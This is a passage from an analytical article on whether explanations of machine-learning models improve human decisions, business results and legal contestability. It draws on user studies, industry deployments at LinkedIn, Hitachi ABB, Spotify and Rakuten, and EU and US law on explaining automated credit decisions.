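He and colleagues calculated the genuine explanations with a method related to Shapley values, then added constraints to make them agree with medical knowledge. Experts judged 74.3% of the resulting items fully correct, up from 52.5%. But the constraints changed only the explanation, not the network that chose the dose. If the network had learned a shortcut, the constraints could have replaced evidence of it with something a doctor would find reasonable. An explanation like this may help a junior clinician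 learn about insulin, but it is a bad way to find out what the network has learned.

### Why the results differ

Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues, which found that explanations based on features or rules often don't improve decisions more than the prediction alone does. More recent results broadly fit this finding, but the exceptions are large enough to need explaining.

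The most plausible account is that explanations help when people can check them against the case. A factory worker can look at the spot a heat map highlights and see whether it has a scratch. Someone answering a logic question has all the relevant facts on the page and can test each step of an argument. By contrast, a heat map that highlights a child's eyes gives a geneticist little to check, because she would have looked at the eyes anyway. An argument that a married graduate probably earns a good salary sounds reasonable even if this particular graduate earns little.

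If this is right, the successes support the verification claim less than they seem to. A worker who finds the scratch has confirmed that the product is defective but has learned much less about whether the model relies on the right evidence in general. A heat map can usefully draw attention to a defect without being a complete or faithful account of the model. The clinicians studied by Jabbour and colleagues had a harder task, because they had to infer from a heat map that the model itself was at fault, and the heat maps did not help them much.

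Checkability can't fully explain these results, because the visual puzzles also had all the necessary information on the page, and written explanations didn't help there. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote those explanations and ChatGPT-5 wrote the LSAT ones, so the difference could be due to the model as well as the task.

The form of an explanation matters too. Showing radiologists five diagnoses with short justifications made them much more likely to accept a wrong one, possibly because a list looks complete and discourages people from considering other diagnoses. In an earlier experiment, Chanda and colleagues showed dermatologists every characteristic the model detected, including doubtful ones, and found no significant gain. In 2025 they showed only the characteristic the model was most confident about.

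Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In several studies, explanations that used similar examples or named medical concepts were associated with both better decisions and better opinions of the system. Heat maps and other attributions more often improved only clinicians' opinions. They call this evidence fragile and treat any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias. They excluded another 90 papers because no health professional had evaluated the explanations.

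Expertise has no consistent effect. The junior clinicians gained most from the insulin explanations and suffered most from the faulty ones. Among the dermatologists, years of experience were unrelated to how much they gained. It may be more useful to distinguish expertise in the subject from knowledge of how models fail. Jabbour's clinicians knew a lot about pneumonia, but that knowledge doesn't prepare anyone to recognize a highlighted bone as a sign of a biased model.

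There may also be better ways than explanations to help people rely on a model appropriately. Raees and Papangelis report that explanations based on features or examples had no effect on appropriate reliance in the experiments they reviewed. The more promising results came from making people think harder about the model's advice or giving them a second opinion. A company could try these measures even if it could not explain its model.

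### What a simulated task leaves out

Experimenters usually include many wrong model answers, because otherwise they would need a huge number of cases to see enough errors. The share of wrong answers can change whether an explanation appears to help. Suppose that, in a yes-or-no task, an explanation makes people follow right advice 5 percentage points more often and wrong advice 20 points more often. If the model is wrong in 40% of cases, as in the logic experiment, accuracy falls by 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 5 = 5 points. If it is wrong in only 5%, accuracy rises by 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 20 = 3.75 points. The same explanation could therefore lower average accuracy in a laboratory and raise it in a hospital, while making doctors worse at catching errors in both.

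The experiments differ from real practice in other ways. Half of the dermatologists' images showed melanomas, whereas most moles in a clinic are harmless. Chanda and colleagues note that their participants also lacked the patient information they would normally have. The radiologists in the GPT-4 experiment had unlimited time for each case, which few hospitals would allow. An online participant who accepts a wrong prediction about a stranger's income loses very little. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, of which 20 used lay participants and seven used simulated AI advice.

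Most of these measures also leave out the consequences of people's decisions. Spitzer and colleagues did not assess how much harm the wrong diagnoses would have caused, although missing a cancer is much worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. In the insulin experiment, a dose counted as good if it was close to the experts' choice, and nobody measured its effect on a patient's blood sugar.

The biggest gap in these experiments is that they don't cover long-term use. Someone who sees the same kind of heat map every day might learn what a normal one looks like and notice when it changes, or they might stop looking after the first few hundred, especially if the model is nearly always right. In that case, by the time a fault that affects one patient in 500 appeared, the doctor would have stopped reading the explanations. The experiments can't show which is more likely, because most people judged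 only 10 to 40 cases.

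## What explanations have done for products and services

Whether explanations improve a company's results depends on what people do differently because of them. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) makes this a standard for research that explains models. By that standard, an insight has practical value if it leads someone to take a decision "that would not have been taken otherwise", for a purpose beyond understanding the model, such as better performance or safety.

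Orgad and colleagues also want researchers to compare explanation methods with ordinary alternatives, such as prompting a language model or fine-tuning it (training it further on examples of the task). This is a demanding requirement, because researchers often compare explanation methods only with each other. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a set of tests in which prompting and fine-tuning often controlled language models better than methods that use the models' internals. They don't expect every study to be useful immediately, and accept that exploratory work can prove useful later.

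An explanation could lead to a useful decision in several ways:

- Developers find a fault and repair the model.
- Staff act on advice that they would otherwise have ignored.
- Customers accept a recommendation.
- Managers learn something about their own business, such as which machine is damaging the goods.

Higher sales are weak evidence that explanations help anyone verify what a model has learned, because an explanation may only need to sound good to persuade a customer. A developer needs a faithful explanation, since a false one would lead to the wrong repair.

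Repairs can be valuable even if no user sees an explanation. Orgad and colleagues describe a 2025 robotics project that estimated how much each recorded demonstration helped or harmed a robot's performance. By removing the harmful demonstrations, the project matched the best existing results with 33% of the training data. But most published repairs, like the correction of the beet-leaf network, involve research models, whereas the evidence from businesses is mainly about staff, customers and factories.

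### LinkedIn's reasons for sales staff

LinkedIn sells recruiting tools, job adverts and training to other companies. Its sales representatives each look after many customers and have to decide whom to approach. *CrystalCandle* (Yang, Negoescu and Ahammad, 2021) describes a system that turns a model's predictions into short written reasons for these representatives. By the end of 2020, more than 5,000 of them were receiving its recommendations.

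One of the models predicts whether a customer will buy more job adverts when its contract comes up for renewal. It is a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and it uses over 100 features. An ordinary attribution for one customer listed "job_view_s4: 0.013" among the top features, which would mean nothing to most sales staff. The system therefore does the following:

1. Calculate each feature's contribution to the customer's score, using a method such as LIME or Shapley values.
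2. Group related features under a readable name. For example, "job_view_s3" and "job_view_s4" are the figures for two months ago and last month, and both belong to "views per job".
3. Put the customer's figures into a template that someone wrote by hand, which gives a sentence such as "Views per job changed from 200 to 300 (+50%) in the last month."
4. Give each sentence the highest contribution of any feature in its group, and rank the sentences.
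5. Drop near-duplicates, such as a sentence about viewers per job when there is already one about views, and show the top few.

The result is a list of facts about the customer, selected by the attribution, with no description of how the model used them. A representative who reads that views rose by 50% has a good reason to call the customer, even if the model gave that figure little weight.

Yang and colleagues first compared these alerts with older ones that followed simple rules, such as recommending any customer whose views per job had risen by more than 10%. Representatives clicked on 5.9% of the new alerts for training products and 2.4% of the old ones. For hiring products, the figures were 2.3% and 1.7%. The new alerts had both a better prediction method and better wording, so the clicks don't show which mattered.

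The researchers then ran a three-month randomised trial. They split each representative's customers into two groups and showed alerts for only one group.

| Product | Measure | With alerts | Without alerts | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job adverts | Upsell rate | 17.0% | 14.0% | 0.084 |
| Job adverts | Average spending per customer | $65,733 | $32,626 | 0.074 |
| Recruiter licences | Upsell rate | 9.6% | 5.9% | 0.214 |
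| Recruiter licences | Average spending per customer | $25,863 | $2,908 | 0.071 |

The upsell rate is the share of sales opportunities that ended with the customer buying more. None of the differences is significant at the usual threshold (*p* < 0.05). The recruiter trial took place during the hiring freezes of the COVID-19 pandemic, which left few sales to count. The $33,000 gap in spending on job adverts should be highly significant, given standard errors of about $4,700 and $4,500, but the published *p*-value is 0.074. Either one of these numbers is wrong or the researchers used an unusual test.

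*Unlocking Sales Growth* (Jena, Yang and Tan, 2023) describes a later, larger trial of a tool that ranks existing customers by how much their spending is likely to grow or shrink. The tool scores customers with boosted trees, which are decision trees trained in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and CrystalCandle writes the reasons for the scores. The team included reasons because sales representatives in a focus group had wanted to check the scores against their own knowledge.

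Each representative saw scores and reasons for a random half of their customers. After six months, with about 4,500 customers in each half, renewal sales relative to target were 8.08% higher in the half with scores and reasons. Jena and colleagues give no *p*-value or margin of error for this figure. They counted only representatives who had opened the tool at least once. This doesn't favour either half, since each representative had customers in both, but the result doesn't apply to representatives who never used the tool.

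The customers in the control half had neither scores nor reasons, so the 8.08% is the effect of the whole tool. The explanations could account for most of that effect or none of it. The tool also collected useful facts about customers in one place, and representatives using the earlier alerts had said that this saved them time. Those facts could have produced some of the benefit even if they had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Neither trial used a deep network, so they are only indirect evidence about explaining one.

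The design may also have exaggerated LinkedIn's gain. Representatives have limited time, so if they spent more of it on customers with scores, they may have neglected the others. If sales rose by 4% in the half with scores and fell by 4% in the half without, the trial would show a difference of about 8%, but LinkedIn would have gained nothing. Giving the tool to only some representatives would have reduced this problem, but Jena and colleagues decided against it because the scores might have affected people's pay.

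They also compared 280 representatives who became regular users with 596 who remained occasional users, matched on region, experience, customer size and other factors. Renewal sales relative to target were 20.4% higher for the regular users. But people who start using a new tool regularly may also be trying harder in other ways, so this is much weaker evidence than the randomised trial.

### Finding the causes of defects

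A chip factory provides a clearer example of an explanation leading to a decision that the company would not otherwise have made. Hitachi ABB makes transistor chips in Switzerland by putting thin slices of silicon, called wafers, through 200 processes. Some chips fail the final electrical test, and it is hard to work out which process damaged them. Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, used records of 1,197 batches to look for the cause:

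1. Train a model to predict a batch's yield, the share of chips that pass, from 3,614 measurements made during production.
2. Calculate a Shapley value *φ*ᵢⱼ for each measurement *j* in each batch *i*.
3. Score each process by adding up the average size of its measurements' Shapley values: *Θ* = Σⱼ (1/*M*) Σᵢ |*φ*ᵢⱼ|, where *M* is the number of batches and the first sum covers the measurements from that process.
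4. For the processes with the highest scores, compare the machines that can do the work and choose the one with the best average Shapley values.

The researchers used boosted trees for the model. They also tried a deep network, but its average error was slightly higher (6.7 points compared with 6.2, on a scale from 0 for the worst batch to 100 for the best).

Two processes stood out. One, which implants impurities in the silicon to change its electrical properties, scored 4.18. The other, which etches material from the surface, scored 2.30. To test the choice of machines, the factory made a new batch of 24 wafers and divided it into four groups of six, treated identically except for the machines used in these two processes. The table shows each group's yield on the same 0-to-100 scale.

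| | Worst-rated etching machine | Best-rated etching machine |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-rated implantation machine | 38.2 | 85.7 |
| Best-rated implantation machine | 50.6 | 86.0 |

Almost all of the improvement came from changing the etching machine, even though the Shapley values had ranked implantation as more important. Senoner and colleagues explain that the factory had used its bad implantation machines more often, so these machines accounted for more of the past variation in yield. A manager who trusted the ranking and could make only one change would have made the less useful one.

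The table compares the worst machines with the best, so it overstates what the factory could expect to gain. The share of chips lost fell by 21.7% from the average in the old records. That figure comes from a single group of six wafers, but the engineers also found plausible physical causes. The loading mechanism on one type of etching machine was scratching the wafers, and two of the implantation machines were prone to particles that made chips fail.

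The company then used the method on another product and changed two etching processes. Losses were 51.3% lower in July and August 2020 than from February to June. There was no control group, so other changes at the factory could have contributed. However, Hitachi ABB confirmed that its standard tools, which relied on correlations and expert knowledge, had not identified these processes. This evidence meets Orgad and colleagues' standard better than the LinkedIn trials do. A stricter test would also compare the method with something simpler, such as listing the average yield of every machine at every step.

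Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds correlations, so a factory has to test each proposed change. The method also can't identify a problem that never varies. If an oven has always been at the wrong temperature, the records contain no better batches to learn from.

*AI Explainability 360* (2021), which describes IBM's explanation software, reports on a chip maker that wanted to predict quality during etching because direct measurements were expensive and could take days. Its engineers asked for a small decision tree, which they could read. IBM's team used an accurate neural network to help train the tree, improving its performance by about 13%. The tree's most important features included certain pressures, acid concentrations and the time since the last cleaning. An engineer began to control some of these more tightly, and the number of wafers within specification rose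 by 1.3%.

The account comes from the software's makers, and a rise of 1.3% could have had other causes. The engineers also read the tree, not the network, so they didn't learn whether the network used the same evidence. This hardly mattered to them, because they wanted to know about the etching.

According to *Wafer Defect Root Cause Analysis with Partial Trajectory Regression* (2025), Shapley values have become the most widely used explanation method in semiconductor analytics, but they are less suitable for diagnosing defects because they ignore the order of the production steps and don't measure how far a process has drifted from its normal state.

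### Explanations that persuade customers

Spotify's home page arranges music in rows, each with an explanation for the recommendation. *Explore, Exploit, and Explain* (McInerney, Lacker and colleagues, 2018) describes Bart, a system that chooses the music and the explanation together. Bart predicts how likely a listener is to play an item when it is shown with a particular explanation, given details such as the listener's region, recent listening and the time of day. It uses a factorization machine, a fairly compact model of how features interact, rather than a deep network.

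Bart usually picks the option with the best prediction, but sometimes picks at random so that it can keep learning. In a simple version of this approach, with *n* options and a small exploration rate *ε*, the chances are

*P*(best option) = 1 − *ε* + *ε*/*n*

*P*(any other option) = *ε*/*n*

The random choices are necessary because early results are unreliable. If listeners would play each of two songs 10% of the time, and Spotify shows each song ten times, the songs will get the same number of plays only 31.3% of the time. A system that always repeated its past successes could permanently drop a good song, or a good explanation, because of bad luck.

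Spotify's patent on Bart, *Personalizing explainable recommendations with bandits*, describes the goal as predicting satisfaction, measured for example by clicks or consumption. McInerney and colleagues are more cautious, and call it an open question whether their measure approximates satisfaction. Bart selects explanations for their expected effect on the listener, so it might choose "Popular in your city" over a more informative reason because it expects more plays. This is harmless enough for songs, but it would be a bad way to choose the reasons a bank gives a loan applicant.

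Spotify tested Bart on its home page, a realistic setting with a great many users. An experiment like this can show which explanations lead to the most listening. To find out whether explanations help at all, the company could add "no explanation" to the options and have the system choose it at random some of the time.

The best kind of explanation may depend on what the customer has at stake, so one that works for one product may not work for another. *Paper Session 1* of RecSys, a conference on recommender systems, includes a study of dating recommendations with 287 participants. The study compared explanations that considered only the person receiving the recommendation with explanations that considered both people. The two-sided explanations worked better when accepting a recommendation had a significant financial or emotional cost, but worse when the cost was close to zero.

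### Rakuten's filter for personal data

In 2025, the Japanese technology company Rakuten deployed a filter for customer messages that uses the internal features of a deep network. Customers can write to Rakuten's AI agents in English or Japanese, and the company wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses before processing the messages further. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, which its staff wrote with Rakuten's, describes how the filter works. Goodfire sells tools for examining the inside of models.

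1. Run the message through Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, and record the activations in one of its middle layers for every token (a word or part of a word).
2. Use a sparse autoencoder to convert these activations into 32,768 features.
3. Give the features to a random forest, which labels each token as a name, address, phone number, email address or none of these.

To avoid training on customers' personal data, the team trained the random forest on messages written by a language model, then tested it on real ones.

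To compare methods, Goodfire used the F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged items that really are personal data) and recall *R* (the share of personal data that the method flags):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Llama's F1 score was 51% when the team prompted it to find the personal data. The filter, which reads features from inside the same model, scored 96%. Large commercial models could do about as well when prompted, but the filter was about 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1. Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, a marketing page about the project, gives the saving as 15 to 500 times.

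The rise from 51% to 96% shows that the network contained information that prompting did not bring out. But it isn't a fair measure of the value of reading features, because the random forest had learned from labelled examples and the prompted model had not. A better comparison is with DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that the team fine-tuned on the task. DeBERTa had the same recall as the filter when a method had to mark each item exactly, and higher recall when marking at least half of the item was enough.

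The filter therefore doesn't clearly pass Orgad and colleagues' test of beating an ordinary alternative. Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning is better for some uses. Its main argument for the filter is that a company already running the small model on every message can add a detector for another kind of data at almost no extra running cost, without affecting the existing detectors. That could help a company with dozens of compliance rules, but Rakuten's four categories are too few to test it well.

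The team also found that the autoencoder's features gave better results than the raw activations on real messages, which surprised them because earlier studies had usually found no such advantage. They suggest several reasons, including the large difference between the invented messages and the real ones. With English messages alone, the raw activations did better, so it is unclear whether another company would benefit from the autoencoder.

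Nobody using Rakuten's agents sees these features, and the filter doesn't give reasons for its decisions. In principle, engineers could inspect the features to check that the filter relies on sensible evidence. Goodfire says it found the features very interpretable in its initial investigations, but it doesn't report the results. The project is good evidence that research on the inside of networks can lead to a useful product, but it provides almost no evidence that explanations help users or staff.

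### Costs and bad incentives

Explanations take work to produce. At LinkedIn, people had to group the features and write the templates by hand, and some of the early sentences confused the sales staff. For example, "Distinct countries of job posts changed value" could refer to the countries where people had viewed the adverts or to those where the customer was looking for candidates. Data scientists met several times with sales representatives to fix such problems. The later recruiter alerts reused more than 80% of the templates from the job-advert alerts and took less than half as long to prepare.

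Explanations can also create risks for a company. Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* that a rejected applicant may use one to challenge the decision or allege discrimination. This is a risk for a lender, but one of the main benefits of an explanation for the applicant. Explanations may also let outsiders work out private details about the people in the training data.

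Greene and colleagues worry mainly about what would happen if companies could sell advertising next to their explanations. They imagine a rejected job applicant who would have got an interview if she had made any one of several changes, such as learning Python, gaining three more years of experience or getting an MBA from a top business school. Learning Python would probably be the quickest and cheapest. But if business schools pay more for advertising, the employer earns more by telling her to get an MBA.

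They simulated this with a public dataset of German loan applicants. They trained a random forest to make the lending decisions, generated counterfactual explanations for 330 applicants, and assumed that advertisers would pay ten times as much for explanations that mentioned property, housing, employment or a telephone. They then scaled the results up to the 75.5 million credit card applications they estimated Americans make each year.

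| Lender's strategy | Advertising revenue per year | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore advertising prices | $4.5 million | |
| Prefer explanations with expensive features | $9.4 million | 110% |
| Add an unnecessary expensive feature | $11.2 million | 151% |
| Reject more applicants | $14.7 million | 229% |
| Add a feature and reject more applicants | $45.1 million | 907% |

The percentages are large, but the amounts are small. Even $45.1 million is only about 60 cents per application. The assumed prices imply that the strictest lender rejects about 66% of applicants instead of 12%, and earns roughly 84 cents for each extra rejection. This would be worthwhile only if the lender expected almost no profit from a new customer. Greene and colleagues note that they left out the income lost by turning away good borrowers.

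Choosing or padding explanations is a more realistic danger, because the lender doesn't have to turn away any business to do it. It would also be hard to detect. If an applicant would get the loan by paying off a debt, it is usually also true that she would get it by paying off the debt and installing a telephone. The padded explanation could therefore pass a check on whether it matches the model's behaviour, even though the telephone is a waste of her money. An auditor would have to look for a shorter or cheaper explanation that the lender could have given.

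### A trial that would isolate the explanation

None of these company studies compares advice with an explanation to the same advice without one. The 2024 experiments with factory workers and radiologists made that comparison, but they measured judgements on individual products and scans, not a company's results. Orgad and colleagues also cite 2025 research by Spillner and colleagues suggesting that explanations don't reliably improve people's performance. They recommend testing with people whether explanations improve their decisions, speed or use of a model's advice.

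A company could settle the matter for its own product by randomly dividing its staff into three groups:

| Group | What staff see | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | Their usual information | *Y*₀ |
| Advice alone | The model's prediction | *Y*₁ |
| Advice with explanation | The same prediction and the reasons for it | *Y*₂ |

The effect of the advice is *Y*₁ − *Y*₀, and the further effect of the explanation is *Y*₂ − *Y*₁. LinkedIn's trials measured only the sum of the two, *Y*₂ − *Y*₀.

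Isolating the explanation takes a much bigger trial, because its effect is probably smaller than that of the whole tool. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two rates that average *p*, at the usual level of significance, each group needs about

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

sales opportunities. For a difference between 14% and 17%, as in LinkedIn's trial for job adverts, that is about 2,300 per group. Now suppose that bare predictions would have raised the rate from 14% to 16%, and the reasons added the last percentage point. Detecting that point would take about 21,600 per group.

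Dividing staff instead of customers stops people shifting their effort from one group to another, but it further increases the number of opportunities needed. One person's sales tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of sales by different people. If each representative handles 20 opportunities with a correlation of 0.05 between them, the company needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many opportunities. That requires about 2,100 representatives per group, or 6,300 in all, while LinkedIn's alerts reached a little over 5,000 in 2020. A smaller company would have to run the trial for longer or measure something more common than a sale, such as whether staff contact the customers that the model recommends. A music service with millions of listeners could run a similar trial on its customers quite easily.

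The company would also need to record how often each group followed predictions that turned out to be wrong, because sales figures wouldn't show whether the explanations helped staff to recognise bad advice. For a product that customers use directly, it should count cancellations and complaints as well as purchases, since a persuasive explanation can lead people to buy something they later regret.

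A fourth group would be useful if the explanations consist of facts about the customer, as LinkedIn's do. Its members would see the prediction with a standard set of facts, chosen without using the model. If they sold as much as the group with real explanations, the company could keep the facts and stop paying for the explanation method.

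## What organisations, customers and the law ask of explanations

A company may have reasons that a sales trial would miss for explaining its models. Its engineers may need explanations for debugging, its customers may insist on them, or a court may order the company to provide one.

### Who sees the explanations

In 2020, most explanations of deployed models went to engineers. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about 50 people in about 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams didn't use explanation methods yet. They hoped explanations would help them find out why a model did badly on some inputs, notice changes in incoming data, answer customers' complaints and pass internal audits. The other 30 or so described how organisations already used explanations.

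Engineers mainly used explanations before releasing a model, to check whether the features it relied on made sense. Of eight examples that Bhatt and colleagues list, five served engineers, three served professionals such as loan officers and content moderators, and none served the people affected by the decisions. Nobody reported using a global explanation of a deployed model, so engineers had to judge what a model had learned in general from explanations of single decisions.

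The organisations kept explanations in-house for several reasons. Some explanations took too long to calculate while a customer waited, some counterfactuals described implausible people, and some explanations risked revealing private data. Explanations also often contradicted the organisation's own experts, sometimes because the model had learned a spurious correlation. Engineers can use such contradictions to look for faults in the model, but many organisations considered close agreement with experts essential to a successful explanation. A company that chooses its explanation method on that basis may end up with one that hides the model's faults.

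The interviews covered a fairly select group, because most of the interviewed organisations that already used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the industry.

More recent papers suggest that little has changed, but they add little new evidence. *X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) says that companies often use explanations as internal debugging tools, citing Bhatt and colleagues. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) says that banks mainly use them to improve their models, citing earlier research and personal experience. There were exceptions even in 2020, such as the written reasons LinkedIn sent to its sales staff.

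### What buyers say and what they do

In a 2026 survey, 71% of finance leaders said they would reject an AI tool that was 99% accurate if it couldn't explain its answers. More than half of organisations said they would pay extra to see more of how an AI tool reaches its decisions. The survey covered more than 2,000 senior finance decision-makers around the world (Davison, 2026, *As AI expands, finance leaders demand transparency*). Sage, which sells accounting software to finance departments, published the results in a white paper with the market research firm IDC. It used them to argue for transparent AI, so it had a commercial interest in the findings.

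It is easy to reject an imaginary tool when the survey question names no rival and no price, but a real buyer has to compare the tool with the alternatives. Suppose a finance team processes 10,000 invoices a month. The unexplained tool makes 100 mistakes, and a rival that explains its decisions is 95% accurate and makes 500. Staff would have to catch 400 mistakes using the rival's explanations just to match the unexplained tool. Some of the 71% might still choose the rival because they have to defend their figures to an auditor.

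What respondents understood by an explanation also matters, and Davison's article doesn't give the exact wording of the question. An accountant may only want to see which invoices a total came from, and a tool could list these without revealing anything about how its network works.

In the same survey, finance professionals reported spending nearly 13 hours a week reconstructing, checking and defending AI outputs. This makes their wish for explanations understandable, but it also suggests that many firms already use AI despite lacking good explanations of its outputs.

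Labarta and colleagues cite an industry report that found a similar gap between what organisations say and what they do. Organisations named a lack of transparency second most often among AI risks, yet it was not among the risks they most commonly tried to reduce. They may not care enough to act, or they may not know how. Górski cites a survey on AI in legal work in which organisations valued effectiveness more than explanations, and argues that companies have much less motivation to provide explanations when no law requires them.

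A seller could learn more by offering customers the same tool with and without explanations, at different prices, and recording which version they buy.

### A refused phone contract

The leading European case on explanations began when a mobile operator in Austria refused a phone contract costing €10 a month to a customer called CK in the judgment published by BAILII. It refused because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit rating firm, had used an automated assessment and found her credit standing insufficient. The firm sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. Yet this information showed her credit standing to be very good.

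CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell her more. The firm appealed, arguing that the remaining information was a trade secret. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the firm had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Vienna's city council then refused to enforce the ruling because it thought the firm had disclosed enough, although the firm had disclosed nothing more since the ruling.

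CK went to court again, and the court asked an expert what information CK needed. The expert's list included the personal data that went into the score, the mathematical formula, and the value CK had received for each factor. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the firm had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether all this was true.

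The Austrian court asked the EU's highest court what the law required. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the press release on its judgment of 27 February 2025, gives the main points:

- The company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough for the person to see what data about them it used, and how.
- It may be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.
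- Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because this is neither concise nor intelligible.
- A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't make trade secrets a general exception.

The judgment left the Austrian court to settle CK's own dispute.

An explanation that CK could understand might still be false, and the one she received apparently was. Most customers would have struggled to follow the expert's formula and list of scores, but these would have given someone a way to check the firm's account. A short description in plain language is easier to read but much harder to verify. Sending disputed material to an authority or court is a sensible compromise, as long as someone there has the skill and time to examine it.

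### Other duties to explain

Several other laws also require companies to explain decisions:

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can get | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic | 2018 |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | An explanation, human intervention and a review | 20 November 2026 |
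| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Certain decisions based on listed high-risk systems | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Apparently 2 August 2026 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refusals of credit | Specific reasons | 1970s |

The credit directive's start date comes from SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). Górski points out that the directive covers more decisions than the GDPR because automated processing only has to be "involved".

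The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed the main duties for listed high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, until 2 December 2027. According to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's note, says that provisions the EU did not postpone took effect on 2 August 2026, and these should include Article 86. However, the postponed sections contain the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so a company might argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 until December 2027.

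Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law gives the same right. Górski concludes that it doesn't cover credit scoring, because the credit directive already provides that right.

In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued circulars saying that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even when they use complex algorithms. The bureau withdrew these circulars on 12 May 2025, but lenders still have this duty. The official commentary on the rule behind it doesn't require a lender to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a reason as short as "length of employment" can be enough if the lender really used it.

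### What a lawful explanation can prove

A lender can meet these duties to explain its decisions even if its model relies on a shortcut. If the network refuses people because of a cue that happened to predict default in the training data, a truthful explanation will include that cue, but the applicant still has to recognise that it is a bad reason. Each explanation also covers only one person's decision, so it reveals little about how the model treats anyone else.

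It may not even show whether that one decision was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, start with a bank that wants to lend to anyone whose chance of repaying is above a threshold *τ*. If *p*(*x*) is the true chance for people with features *x*, the right decision is

*d*(*x*) = 1 (lend) if *p*(*x*) > *τ*, and 0 (refuse) otherwise

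The bank doesn't know *p*(*x*), so it uses a model's estimate. The decision is wrong when the estimate and the true chance fall on opposite sides of *τ*.

Suppose the bank refuses an applicant who earns €30,000 and tells her that €30,100 would have been enough. She objects that two people so alike should get the same answer. If she is right, the model is wrong about one of them, but it could be wrong about the person on €30,100, whom the bank should also have refused. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that this kind of objection shows only that the model is wrong about the applicant or someone like her. Nearly every model makes some errors of this kind, so the bank has little reason to reverse its decision.

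LIME is even less useful to the loan applicant. It might indicate that asking for a larger loan would raise her score, which seems absurd. If larger loans are riskier, the model's estimates must be wrong for some applications similar to hers, but perhaps by too little to change anyone's decision. Freiesleben and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about anchors, a type of explanation that lists conditions under which the model nearly always gives the same answer.

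They recommend three other kinds of evidence. The applicant could show that the bank has her details wrong and that the model would accept her with the correct ones. She could offer relevant facts that the model did not use, as a student accused of cheating might produce early drafts of an essay. Or the bank could report whether equally good versions of its model give different decisions about her.

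This last proposal uses the Rashomon set, the many models that fit the data about equally well. Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, and 30 would give her the loan. If she should get it, 70 of the models are wrong about her, and if she shouldn't, 30 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong:

*P*(wrong) ≥ min(share that accept, share that refuse)

The disagreement among the models shows that her result depended partly on which one the bank happened to train, and it would be a good reason for a loan officer to look at her case again. It doesn't mean that her refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong, because the bank's model is one of the 70 that refuse her, and if refusing is right, all 70 are right.

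### Explanations as grounds for a complaint

The best reply to Freiesleben and colleagues is that an explanation can be useful without proving a decision wrong. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, require only that it show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review. This lower standard accounts for much of the difference between the two papers. CK's case meets it easily, because she could see that a refusal didn't fit a very good credit rating without knowing what the model had learned.

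Counterfactuals help most in cases of discrimination. An applicant has strong grounds for a complaint if an employer's model rejected him but would have offered him an interview had he been white, with everything else unchanged. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical grounds aside, so their proof doesn't count against using counterfactuals this way.

It is hard to choose the right counterfactual. Huang and Grote imagine an applicant called Kenji, who would have got a job with one more year of experience, but would also have got it if he were white. The employer would much rather disclose the counterfactual about experience, and could do so without saying anything false, like the imagined employer that recommended an expensive MBA to sell advertising.

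To rule out discrimination, someone would also have to check combinations of characteristics. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if she were a white man. If each of *n* characteristics has one alternative, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to test, or 31 for five characteristics.

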